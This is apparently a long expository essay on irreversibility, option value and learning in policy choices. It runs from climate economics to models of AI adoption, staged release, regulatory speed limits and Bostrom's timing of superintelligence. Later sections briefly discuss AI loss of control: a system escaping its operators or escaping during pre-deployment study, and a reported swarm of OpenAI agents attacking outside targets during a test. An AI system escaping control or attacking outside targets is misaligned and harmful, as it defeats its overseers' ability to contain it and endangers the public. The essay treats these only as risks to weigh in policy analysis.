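Carbon dioxide stays in the air for roughly a century, which is a reason to emit less until the damage is better known. But a power company that replaces its coal plants cannot get the money back if warming proves mild, which is a reason to delay the replacement. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between these two reasons. According to Gollier and colleagues, his model requires a country to control at least as many emissions in the next period as in this one, and under that rule a precautionary policy is no longer best.

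Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes an earlier model by Kolstad with the same tension. If cutting emissions involves no sunk (unrecoverable) cost, faster learning lowers first-period emissions, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them.

Pindyck's own model is about when to adopt a policy. A government can end all emissions of a pollutant at a sunk cost. The harm per unit of pollution changes unpredictably from year to year, so the government always knows the present harm but never the future harm. In the simplest version, it should act when the harm reaches a certain multiple of the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting. If the harm has no upward or downward trend, the multiple is b/(b − 1), with

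b = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the annual volatility of the harm. With r at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, b and the multiple are both 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as the ordinary rule requires. The multiple is about 1.4 with σ at 10 percent and about 3.7 with σ at 40 percent. These values illustrate the formula and are not estimates of climate damage.

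A pollutant that lasts longer justifies earlier action. At the same discount rate, the level of harm at which the government should act is one-fifth lower for a gas that never leaves the air than for one that decays by 1 percent a year. But uncertainty raises this threshold by the same multiple for both gases. In this version, each unit of pollution does the same harm however much is already in the air, so polluting less now does not make a later policy more valuable. The sunk cost of the policy is therefore the only irreversibility that gives waiting an option value.

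Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his theorem does not apply. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an empirical model by the economist David Maddison. For most parameter values, they found that countries should cut emissions less today if they may learn more about the damage later than if they will not. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, likewise found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposing effects.

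Caution about AI can be irreversible, like building a power plant that nobody needs. A cautious developer may lose a lead over rivals that it cannot regain, or lawmakers may pass a ban that they cannot repeal. Benefits forgone through caution are a different kind of loss, because they leave later choices open.

### When acting produces the information

Epstein's planner learns by waiting. Miller and Lad (1984) and Freeman (1984) raised cases where people learn only by developing, and in those cases quasi-option value can become a reason to develop.

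Suppose a stretch of coast is divided into ten blocks and has a 0.3 probability of holding a lot of oil. Each developed block is worth 20 more than an undeveloped one if the oil is there and 10 less if it is not. Developing a block therefore loses 1 on average, so a planner who expects to learn nothing leaves the coast alone and gets 0.

If a survey will show next year whether there is oil, she can wait and develop all ten blocks only if there is oil, which is worth 0.3 × 200, or 60. She could instead drill one block now and learn the same thing, but that is worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 10, or 53, so she should wait for the survey.

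Without the survey, the planner can learn only by drilling. Waiting is then worth 0, while drilling one block is still worth 53. The block loses 1 on average, but drilling it lets her decide whether to develop the other nine after seeing the result, and that option is worth 54. The value of learning is now a reason to develop rather than wait.

Exploration is worthwhile if she must drill up to eight blocks to learn the answer, but not nine, because each further block costs another 7 on average. The result also assumes that a failed well damages only its own block. If it ruined the whole coast, a loss of 100, one exploratory well would be worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100, or −10, and she should not drill it. In some economic models of AI adoption, firms also learn only by using the technology, and a trial is attractive only if the loss from failure is small enough to bear.

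Restraint can also produce information. Biologists, for instance, cannot study a forest after it is cleared. Graham-Tomasi expects that in many cases people will learn more if they conserve a resource, which strengthens the irreversibility effect.

Global warming involves both kinds of learning. Laboratories and satellites gather evidence however much countries emit, but some facts about the damage emerge only as the planet warms. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2018) calculate that the best carbon price grows faster than the economy while past warming has been too slight to reveal its long-run cost, and more slowly once warming generates information.

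### A catastrophe that ends all later choice

Models of gradual climate damage are good evidence about harms that build up while people can still respond. They show that the chance to learn may barely affect today's best decision, and may even favour taking more risk now. But in the example from Gollier and colleagues, the planner with γ = 2 can consume more today because she expects to adjust later, which nobody could do after human extinction.

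A short calculation shows what changes. Let x be the scale of some dangerous activity today, B(x) its immediate benefit, h(x) the probability that it causes a catastrophe that ends all later choice, and V the value of the future if it does not. If the outcome after a catastrophe counts as 0, the planner maximises

B(x) + (1 − h(x))V.

The planner expands the activity until the benefit of one more unit equals the extra probability of catastrophe times V, the value of the future. If one more unit adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and V is 1,000, that unit must bring a benefit of at least 1. If better research is on the way and raises V to 1,200, the unit must bring at least 1.2. Better information therefore makes the planner more cautious because she has more to lose, whether or not prudence exceeds twice risk aversion. This argument assumes that today's activity affects neither what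 she will learn nor how good a surviving future will be, which many supporters of AI would dispute.

Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, built a climate model with such a catastrophe. The catastrophe reduces utility to zero forever, and its hazard may rise with the stock of pollutant. If the hazard is constant, the planner adds it to her discount rate. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent a year, a benefit of 100 fifty years from now is worth about 14 today instead of 23. Pindyck, discussing an earlier version, therefore thought this kind of uncertainty had only a very limited effect. If the hazard depends on the stock, however, cutting emissions also makes the catastrophe less likely. Narain and Fisher found that in the long run society should invest more in cutting emissions if the pollutant does not decay,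 but that it makes no difference whether the equipment is a sunk cost. With a rising hazard, these results hold only under certain conditions, and they depend on how the model defines a sunk cost.

The planner in this model never learns anything, because adding learning would have made the equations too hard to solve. Cutting emissions protects her but gives her no information. The model therefore cannot show whether waiting for research is worthwhile, though it shows that an irreversible hazard can justify restraint even without learning.

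The value of extinction is also hard to calibrate. Economists estimate γ from how people save and gamble, and those choices depend only on differences in utility between levels of consumption. How bad extinction would be depends on the level of utility itself. With γ = 2, the usual utility formula is −1/w, which is negative at every level of consumption, so a catastrophe that set utility to zero would count as an improvement. A modeller can add a constant to prevent this, but cannot estimate its size from data on savings or emissions.

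### A checklist for any technology

The conditions below are together sufficient for the irreversibility effect, in which a planner who expects better information is no more willing to take an irreversible step now than one who does not, and may be less willing. The effect can also hold when one of the conditions fails.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The step removes later options. | A planner who has taken the step can also use the information, so better information may make her more willing to take it. |
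| Holding back commits nothing that the planner cannot recover. | Two irreversibilities oppose each other, and the outcome depends on their sizes. |
| The information arrives whether or not anyone takes the step. | Some or all of the quasi-option value belongs to taking the step, perhaps on a small scale. |
| The planner will act on what she learns, and nobody else will take the step while she waits. | Waiting may lose benefits without preventing the harm. |
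| Either the step is all-or-nothing, or information is worth more to her the less of it she has already taken. | Better information can lead her to take a larger step today. |
| The step affects her later welfare only through the options it removes. | If harm builds up with use and she can still adjust later, her prudence must also be more than twice her risk aversion. |

The prospect of learning more can affect what the planner does today only if she also expects that some findings would lead her to go ahead and others to hold back.

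## Models of AI adoption: learning from time or learning from use

Economists who model AI adoption disagree about how fast it should happen, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and conclude that adoption should start slowly. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the evidence arrives only through use, which can give a planner a reason to adopt AI sooner. Both papers are about deployment across an economy, so they apply to frontier training only to the extent that training a system carries the same dangers as using it and people learn the same things from both.

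### Evidence that comes with time

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, every sector using it suffers damage each year in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Their example is secondary education, where schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

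Let μ be the planner's belief, as a probability, that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it has a chance of λ per year of arriving. Each year without a disaster makes her more confident, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the speed:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

With μ at 20 percent and λ at 5 percent, her belief falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year. After twenty years without a disaster, it is 8.4 percent.

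The belief falls at this speed even if no sector has adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, though they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. By holding back, the planner can limit how many sectors are using the technology when the disaster comes, but she cannot prevent or postpone it.

Until then any sector can switch back freely, so she has only to compare this year's gain from using the technology with the loss she risks this year. Let O and N be what a sector produces with the old and the new technology, g and G their growth rates, r the discount rate, and η the chance that a sector cannot switch back. Suppose the yearly damage in a sector is k times what it produces with the new technology. The sector should adopt when

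N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (k − 1)N/(r − G)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right side, μλη is the chance that the disaster comes this year and the sector is stuck with the technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output, both continuing forever.

In their numerical example, r is 4 percent, g is 2 percent and η is one half. The two technologies start out equally productive, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They set the initial μ at 20 percent, double the median estimate of extinction risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser misuses. They took the new technology's growth advantage from a forecast of what AI and other automation would add to American growth.

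If G is 2.6 percent, by year 20 the new technology produces 1.127 for every 1 from the old. The chance of a disaster with no way back in that year is 0.21 percent. In a sector where k is 1, the loss from being stuck is 50, so the expected loss is about 0.105. This is less than the gain of 0.127, so the sector should adopt. Where k is 2, the loss from being stuck is about 130 and the expected loss is 0.27, so the sector should wait.

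Applying the rule year by year gives the share of sectors that should be using the technology, if no disaster has happened.

| Year | Belief that a disaster will happen | Adoption if G is 2.6% | Adoption if G is 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates because the expected loss in a sector is proportional to μ. When μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much damage. Once μ is small, it halves about every fourteen years, so the limit on acceptable damage rises faster each year and more sectors fall below it. The published article proves that adoption must eventually accelerate in this way. The working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), had the inequality in that proof backwards.

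The slow start is also partly due to the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one in year 0. If it began 20 percent ahead, the same rule would start adoption in about year 3 instead of year 18, and finish it in about year 35 instead of year 43. The example's forty years therefore depend on one set of assumptions, and the paper stresses how uncertain the inputs are.

### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

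The last two columns of the table show the paper's most surprising result. A technology that grows at 3.8 percent a year reaches the first sectors in about year 9, sooner than one that grows at 2.6 percent, because its advantage builds up faster. But from about year 22 on, it should be in fewer sectors than the slower-growing technology.

The damage in a stuck sector grows with the technology. At a 4 percent discount rate, a loss that grows at 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 71 times its first year's amount, and one that grows at 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times. Delay also loses little when the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, because a benefit that arrives a year late is then nearly as valuable as one that arrives on time. As the growth rate G approaches the discount rate, the best amount of adoption falls to zero.

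This result holds only if the damage in a sector exceeds what the new technology produces there and keeps growing forever. In sectors with smaller damage, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, because otherwise the total value of the future is infinite. At a discount rate of 4 percent, it cannot describe an economy in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year.

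Companies in the model adopt too early because they count only their own share of the damage. In one version a company counts the square root of k instead of k, so it treats damage of four times output as if it were twice output. With G at 2.6 percent, every sector would adopt by about year 31 instead of year 43. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would adopt early when it should adopt late. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore would correct both mistakes, but a regulator would have to know the damage in each sector.

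### Evidence that comes only with use

Joshua Gans's model has two periods and a planner who chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI in the first. Full adoption yields a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, causes damage d, which is larger than b. Both are proportionally smaller under partial adoption. The planner's prior probability that AI is harmful is μ. If it is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period is also x, so if nobody adopts AI in that period, nobody learns whether it is harmful.

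Suppose b = 1, d = 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, so a gain in the second period counts for nine-tenths of the same gain in the first. A planner who expects to learn nothing adopts if 1 − 5μ is positive, that is, if μ is below 0.20.

Suppose she can learn from use and can also withdraw AI afterwards. Full adoption reveals the truth by the end of the first period. Her expected payoff in that period is 1 − 5μ. In the second, she keeps AI only if it proved harmless, which is worth 0.9(1 − μ). The total is 1.9 − 5.9μ, so she should adopt if μ is below about 0.32. At a prior of 0.25, she loses 0.25 on average in the first period and gains 0.675 in the second. Partial adoption never beats both full adoption and no adoption here. Gans's 2024 conference draft gives a different cut-off, which would be 0.46 here, because it has a minus sign where its payoffs require a plus.

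If she cannot withdraw AI, whatever share adopts in the first period must keep it in the second. Provided that she would extend AI to everyone after seeing no harm, her expected total is

(x + 0.9)(1 − 5μ) + 3.6μx(1 − x).

The first term is her expected payoff from adopting x now and everything later without learning. The second is the value of learning. With probability μx she discovers the harm and can then keep AI out of the remaining 1 − x of the economy, avoiding a net loss of 4 per unit, or 3.6 after discounting. Learning is worth nothing if x is 0, because she observes no use of AI, or if x is 1, because AI is already in the whole economy.

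Full adoption is then best only if the prior μ is below 1/8.6, or about 0.12. The best share is about 73 percent when μ is 0.15 and half when μ is 0.20. It is still 41 percent when μ reaches about 0.23, where the expected total falls to zero, and above that she should not adopt at all. The draft's printed formulas put this last cut-off at 0.27 and also give wrong shares between the two cut-offs. When μ is 0.15, for example, they give a best share of about 103 percent of the economy, which is impossible.

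Gans compares this with a laboratory test that takes one period to produce results and does not depend on adoption. The table includes the case of a perfect test.

| How the planner learns | Can she withdraw AI? | Adopt fully now if μ is below | Adopt nothing now if μ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| By use | Yes | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| By use | No | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| By a perfect laboratory test | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
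| By a perfect laboratory test | No | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Suppose a planner cannot withdraw AI once she has adopted it. If her prior is 0.15, she should wait for the laboratory result if there is a laboratory, and otherwise adopt AI in about three quarters of the economy at once. Either way she adopts less at first than a planner who expects to learn nothing, so the irreversibility effect holds. If her prior is 0.22, the effect reverses when she can learn from use. She would not adopt AI if she expected to learn nothing, but the chance to learn by using it leads her to adopt it in over two-fifths of the economy, much like the oil company that drills one exploratory well.

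Correcting the formulas changes the cut-offs but not the draft's main conclusions. The published article, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), also concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption.

The cut-offs depend more on the length of the future than on anything in the draft's algebra. If the second period represents many years and has a weight of 9 instead of 0.9, a planner who can withdraw AI should try it at any prior probability of harm below 0.71, because she risks one bad period to gain many good ones. If she cannot withdraw it, she should adopt it fully only at priors below about 0.02 and not at all at priors above about 0.25. With a long future, her ability to withdraw AI matters far more than her prior.

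### Can people stop using AI?

Gans fixes in advance whether adoption can be reversed, and Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being stuck with AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models one way reversibility could depend on use. In this model, people do a task with their own skill or with AI, and they tend to copy whoever is more successful. Skill improves with practice and fades with reliance on AI.

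In this population, a temporary rise in AI's benefit, such as a period of low prices, can leave people relying on AI after the benefit returns to its original level, because they have lost the skill that would make it worthwhile to go back. Two populations with the same adoption level and average skill can also end up in opposite states, depending on whether the experts are among the users. A planner who begins in Gans's reversible case might therefore be in his irreversible case by the time she sees the harm. This result is also theoretical and does not establish how quickly real workers lose skills.

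To make withdrawal easier, Gans recommends funding less popular AI designs. Market pressure and scientists' incentives push developers towards a few designs, so there may be nothing else to switch to by the time harm appears. He also wants governments to invest in limiting damage, for example through social security and defences against cyberattacks. In his reversible case, this investment partly replaces early adoption, since a planner who can limit the damage gains less from learning about it early.

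### A speed limit

The planners in these models have the same evidence as everybody else, but a real regulator faces a company that knows more about its own systems and may gain more from success, or suffer less from harm, than the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo study this problem in a model with both kinds of learning. At each date, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back. The regulator can tax the company, cap its scale or do both, and can adjust the rule as public information arrives.

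Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled by each date and charges nothing below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level to which she would scale the technology herself if she controlled it and had only the public information. In Gans's irreversible example with a prior of 0.15, such a cap would hold adoption to 73 percent in the first period. The regulator would then lift it if no harm appeared, and otherwise keep it at 73 percent.

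Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each rule by its worst case, the combination of company knowledge and motives under which the public does worst. They prove that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. Their proof begins with the case where the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule could do better for the public than the regulator choosing the pace herself, so no rule can guarantee more than her own best result.

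The second step, which takes up most of the proof, is to show that the speed limit always achieves at least this much. If the company scales up to the limit, the public gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it must have a reason, such as having private evidence of danger or wanting to wait for more evidence. Because the company is more willing to take risks than the public, any reason that leads it to stop would also lead the public to want it to stop.

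For example, suppose that the public would gain 10 from further scaling if the technology is good and lose 10 if it is bad, while the company would gain 10 or lose 5. The company holds back only when the probability that the technology is good is below one third, but the public would want it to hold back at any probability below one half. A company's decision to go slower than the limit is therefore good for the public, given what the company knows.

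A tax lacks this guarantee. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, the worst case under a simple tax on research is a company that learns just enough to stay slightly optimistic. It continues because the tax never quite outweighs the gains it expects, whereas a cap would stop it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) adds that the worst case can be arbitrarily bad without the right kind of rule.

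They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway. Governments often announce rules that they later have an incentive to relax, and a company that expects this will plan around it.

The theorem establishes the form of a good rule but not the right speed. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous and an estimate of the harm, and if she underestimates either, the cap will be too high. The worst-case analysis allows for her mistakes about the company but not about the technology. The theorem also assumes that the company is at least as willing to take risks as the public. If fear of lawsuits made a company too cautious, a speed limit would not make it move faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set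 the limits and how anyone would enforce them.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a system in stages, first to a small group and then, if nothing goes wrong, to everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles derive such a policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A regulator decides whether a new algorithm can go straight to the public or must first go through a sandbox, a controlled trial with restricted use. After the trial, she either allows the release or makes the developer withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm does not, because developers differ in how much harm they expect and the regulator cannot observe their expectations.

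The value of a trial depends on how much it reveals at a small scale. Suppose Gans's planner has a prior of 0.25 and cannot withdraw AI once it is adopted. If a trial in one-twentieth of the economy gives her only a one-in-twenty chance of noticing the harm, it is not worthwhile, and she should do nothing. If the same trial is certain to reveal the truth, it is worth about 0.62, nearly as much as a free and perfect laboratory test (0.675). *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

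Acemoglu and Lensman use the word "sandbox" differently, for a policy that lets sectors where the technology could do little damage adopt it freely and bars the rest from using it until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving companies alone. It gives the planner more time but no experience, since in their model the planner learns nothing from the sectors inside the sandbox. They note that experiments in a few sectors might be worthwhile if early use did teach people something, and leave the question to later work.

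There is little evidence on how well sandboxes work in practice. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviews the decade since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology companies. She finds evidence suggesting that sandboxes help the companies taking part, but none on whether the resulting products benefit anyone else or how sandboxes affect regulation more broadly. Guerreiro and colleagues' result requires the regulator to learn from the trial and act on it, and Allen's review gives little evidence either way on whether regulators do.

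Companies also decide how much outsiders learn from a release. *Real Option AI* (Buhai 2025) models a company that chooses when to publish noisy signals of its system's performance and safety, and when to release an upgrade. In the model, the company pauses publication before a major change if pausing costs little. Regulators relying on staged release would therefore need their own source of data during the early stages.

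*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a paper by an investor, models the simpler choice of a company considering a pilot for its own purposes. In this model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills the company expects to gain are worth more than the pilot costs. As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress can delay full deployment, but here the reason is that a system installed today may gain little from next year's improvement. The paper leaves out harm to anyone but the company, so it is weak evidence about what society should do.

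### Which assumption fits which danger

Gans's assumption suits harms that depend on how millions of people respond. *AI harms and adoption*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper in that journal, gives the replacement of workers as an example of something that is hard to assess without real deployment. A laboratory can measure whether AI writes a good legal memo, but not how many junior lawyers firms will hire five years later. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products such as drugs, where results in the test resemble results outside it, but miss the effects of people adapting to one another.

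Both papers use schools as an example and draw opposite lessons. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools could not give up language models that proved harmful. Gans worries that schools would delay adopting something useful, because a short trial would show AI making assessment harder and demotivating students but would end before personalised teaching emerged. They could both be right, in which case schools would discover the harm only by using AI, and by then could not go back. The table covers this case in the irreversible row for learning by use, where the best policy is often partial adoption.

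Developers can learn about deliberate misuse partly from testing before release and partly from use. Laboratory tests can show whether a system will help someone write malicious software before anyone else has access to it. They reveal much less about how many criminals will use the system and how well defenders will cope. If each attack does limited damage, a staged release can provide that information without unacceptable harm. But the damage from a single attack with an engineered virus might not be limited, and then the early stages could do as much harm as full release.

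Loss of control fits both models badly. In Gans's model, the planner survives harm in the first period and learns from it. If a system escaped its operators and could not be stopped, she might have no second period in which to use that knowledge. A smaller release might not reduce the loss either, because one copy might be enough to cause it. A larger loss also lowers the cut-offs. If d is 500 instead of 5, the reversible cut-off falls from 0.32 to 0.0038. The cut-off without learning by use would be 0.002, so learning by use still makes the planner bolder, but she would go ahead only if she thought catastrophe very unlikely.

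Neither paper claims to cover this case. Gans has in mind the kinds of harm people feared from earlier information technology. He notes that most worries about catastrophe concern artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human abilities, rather than the prediction tools he models. Acemoglu and Lensman measure harm in lost output and acknowledge that extinction may not fit that treatment. Their example nevertheless takes its initial belief of 20 percent from a survey about extinction, which is a different event from the one in their equations.

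Their belief equation has a further problem when the technology is still improving, because the planner holds a single belief about all versions of it. Thirty years without a disaster, most of them with weaker versions, make her confident about much stronger ones. For loss of control, a good record with weak systems may be poor evidence about strong ones, because a system too weak to escape will stay contained whether or not it would escape if it could.

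A clean record should be more reassuring when a dangerous system would probably have shown itself already. Suppose a planner starts with a 20 percent belief that a system is dangerous and sees no sign of danger. If a dangerous system would have shown signs with probability 0.6, her belief should fall to about 9 percent. If that probability was only 0.05, her belief should fall only to about 19 percent. Lesser failures that come before a catastrophe raise this probability. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on outside targets was such a failure, and it happened during a test rather than after a general release. A planner cannot get the probability from a model of adoption and has to estimate it from how such systems behave in tests.

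## Models that count the benefits lost by waiting

In the worked example of frontier training, waiting forfeits 10 of a safe system's benefit, but that figure was an assumption. If the probability of danger stays at 0.1 and the loss at 500, a planner who would learn the whole truth by waiting should wait unless the forfeited benefit, c, is above about 56, which is more than half the value of a safe system.

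That seems unlikely if a period is a year and the benefits could last for centuries. But some of the people who would benefit will die before the benefits arrive. About 62 million people die each year, and a cure that arrives next year can't help someone who dies this year. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes this loss in a series of models of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people.

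### Forty years of life against 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, while everyone now alive will die fairly soon without much better medicine. He counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

His first sum compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose a successful launch ended ageing and held everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

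(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life and made it no better, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Using a threshold of this kind is like comparing 49 with 0 in the worked example, where training now beat never training but waiting to learn was worth 90. Similarly, a launch with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone easily passes Bostrom's first test, but it would pass just as easily in ten years, when it might be much safer, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait.

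### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's second model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year before the launch, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. After a successful launch the rate is m₁, about 0.07 percent. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed share g each year as safety research advances. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

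t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if that is negative. In other words, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If g is 10 percent a year, that level is about 19 percent. One more year of research would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people would die, each of whom would otherwise have had an 81 percent chance of a very long life, so waiting would also lose about 2 points. Waiting therefore gains more than it loses only until the risk falls to about 19 percent.

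| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years where the table above has 31, but the paper's own formula gives 31.

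When the risk today is 50 percent, the planner should not wait if research is very slow, because a year of research saves fewer people than die during that year. If research is very fast, she should wait only briefly, because the risk soon becomes negligible. The best wait is longest when research speed is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

The planner in this model knows from the start how fast the risk will fall, so she learns nothing by waiting and gains only from the lower risk. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting nine years raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910. The postponement value, which is usually negative, is positive here. Bostrom also presents a version with safety tests, in which the planner both learns about the risk and reduces it.

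Even on his own terms, the waits for people now alive are probably too short. The model's constant death rate of 2.5 percent would mean some 200 million deaths a year among about 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual number. That rate gives the right average remaining life, but it spreads deaths evenly over all ages, when most people die old. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the model implies. At the actual rate of about 0.8 percent, and with the launch risk falling by 10 percent a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk was about 6 percent instead of 19. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so for a delay of a decade or two, the right level of risk at which to launch lies between 6 and 19 percent.

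### Discounting and the value of extra years

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and one of 40 years counts as about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Discounting also lengthens the best wait, which rises from zero to 29 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year.

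Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. In the same case, at the same discount rate, the planner should again launch at once. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, even if life after a successful launch would be infinitely good. When that life would be far better than life now, she cares only about reaching it, and a safer launch makes that more likely.

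Most people also value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with a relative risk aversion of 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value health. Someone with that figure would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning to take the gamble. The figure applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with the γ that economists estimate from saving and spending. Including this risk aversion lengthens the wait modestly, from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

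The best time to launch in this model depends heavily on the claim that AI would end ageing, but hardly at all on how many centuries people would live afterwards. Without discounting, and with the risk falling by 10 percent a year, the planner should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 percent if people would then live 1,400 years, and 19.2 percent if they would live forever. Replacing 1,400 years with a million would therefore change little, although some critics call the 1,400 figure arbitrary and think a million would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the planner should wait until the risk was about 6 percent, which would lengthen the wait from nine years to almost twenty.

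Bostrom can take death rates from life tables and risk aversion from surveys, but he has no data on the risk of a launch or on how fast research reduces it. His tables therefore show how long to wait under a range of assumptions, from a 1 percent risk to a 99 percent risk and from no safety progress to a 99 percent cut in risk each year. In his model, someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year should not wait at all, while someone who thinks it is 80 percent should wait about 14 years, but the model provides no way to determine which estimate of the risk is right.

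### A pause after the system exists

Safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom divides the future into a first phase, before anyone can build artificial general intelligence, and a second, in which developers have it but have not yet deployed it widely. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the second begins, they can run the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that safety research then advances very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about a year, at roughly the old pace for several years, and very little for a long time after that.

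His rule for a steady pace shows roughly how this works. Suppose the launch risk is 30 percent on the day the system exists, and research cuts it by 50 percent in the first year and by 10 percent a year after that. During the first year, the planner should wait as long as the risk is above 3 percent. By the end of that year the risk has fallen to 15 percent. Progress then slows, and at the slower pace she should launch if the risk is below 19 percent, so the best pause lasts exactly one year.

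In most of the cases Bostrom calculates, the best pause after the system exists lasts from a few months to a few years. If the planner can also speed up the first phase, she often should, to reach the period when safety research is most productive. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause would be shorter if the death rate rose in the second phase, perhaps because AI almost as capable as the system spreads biological weapons, and longer if a medical breakthrough arrived without superintelligence.

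The advice agrees with Amodei's view that researchers can learn more from studying stronger models than they could from the models of 2023. But the model assumes the burst of safety progress, and the size of that burst largely determines the length of the pause. The model also assumes that all the danger arises at deployment. If the system can escape while researchers are studying it, a pause in the second phase comes too late, because the developer has already done the frontier training. Most of the reason to hurry through the first phase would also disappear.

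### Growth against extinction

Besides longer life, AI might bring faster economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his first model, the AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, and each year carries a 1 percent chance of extinction.

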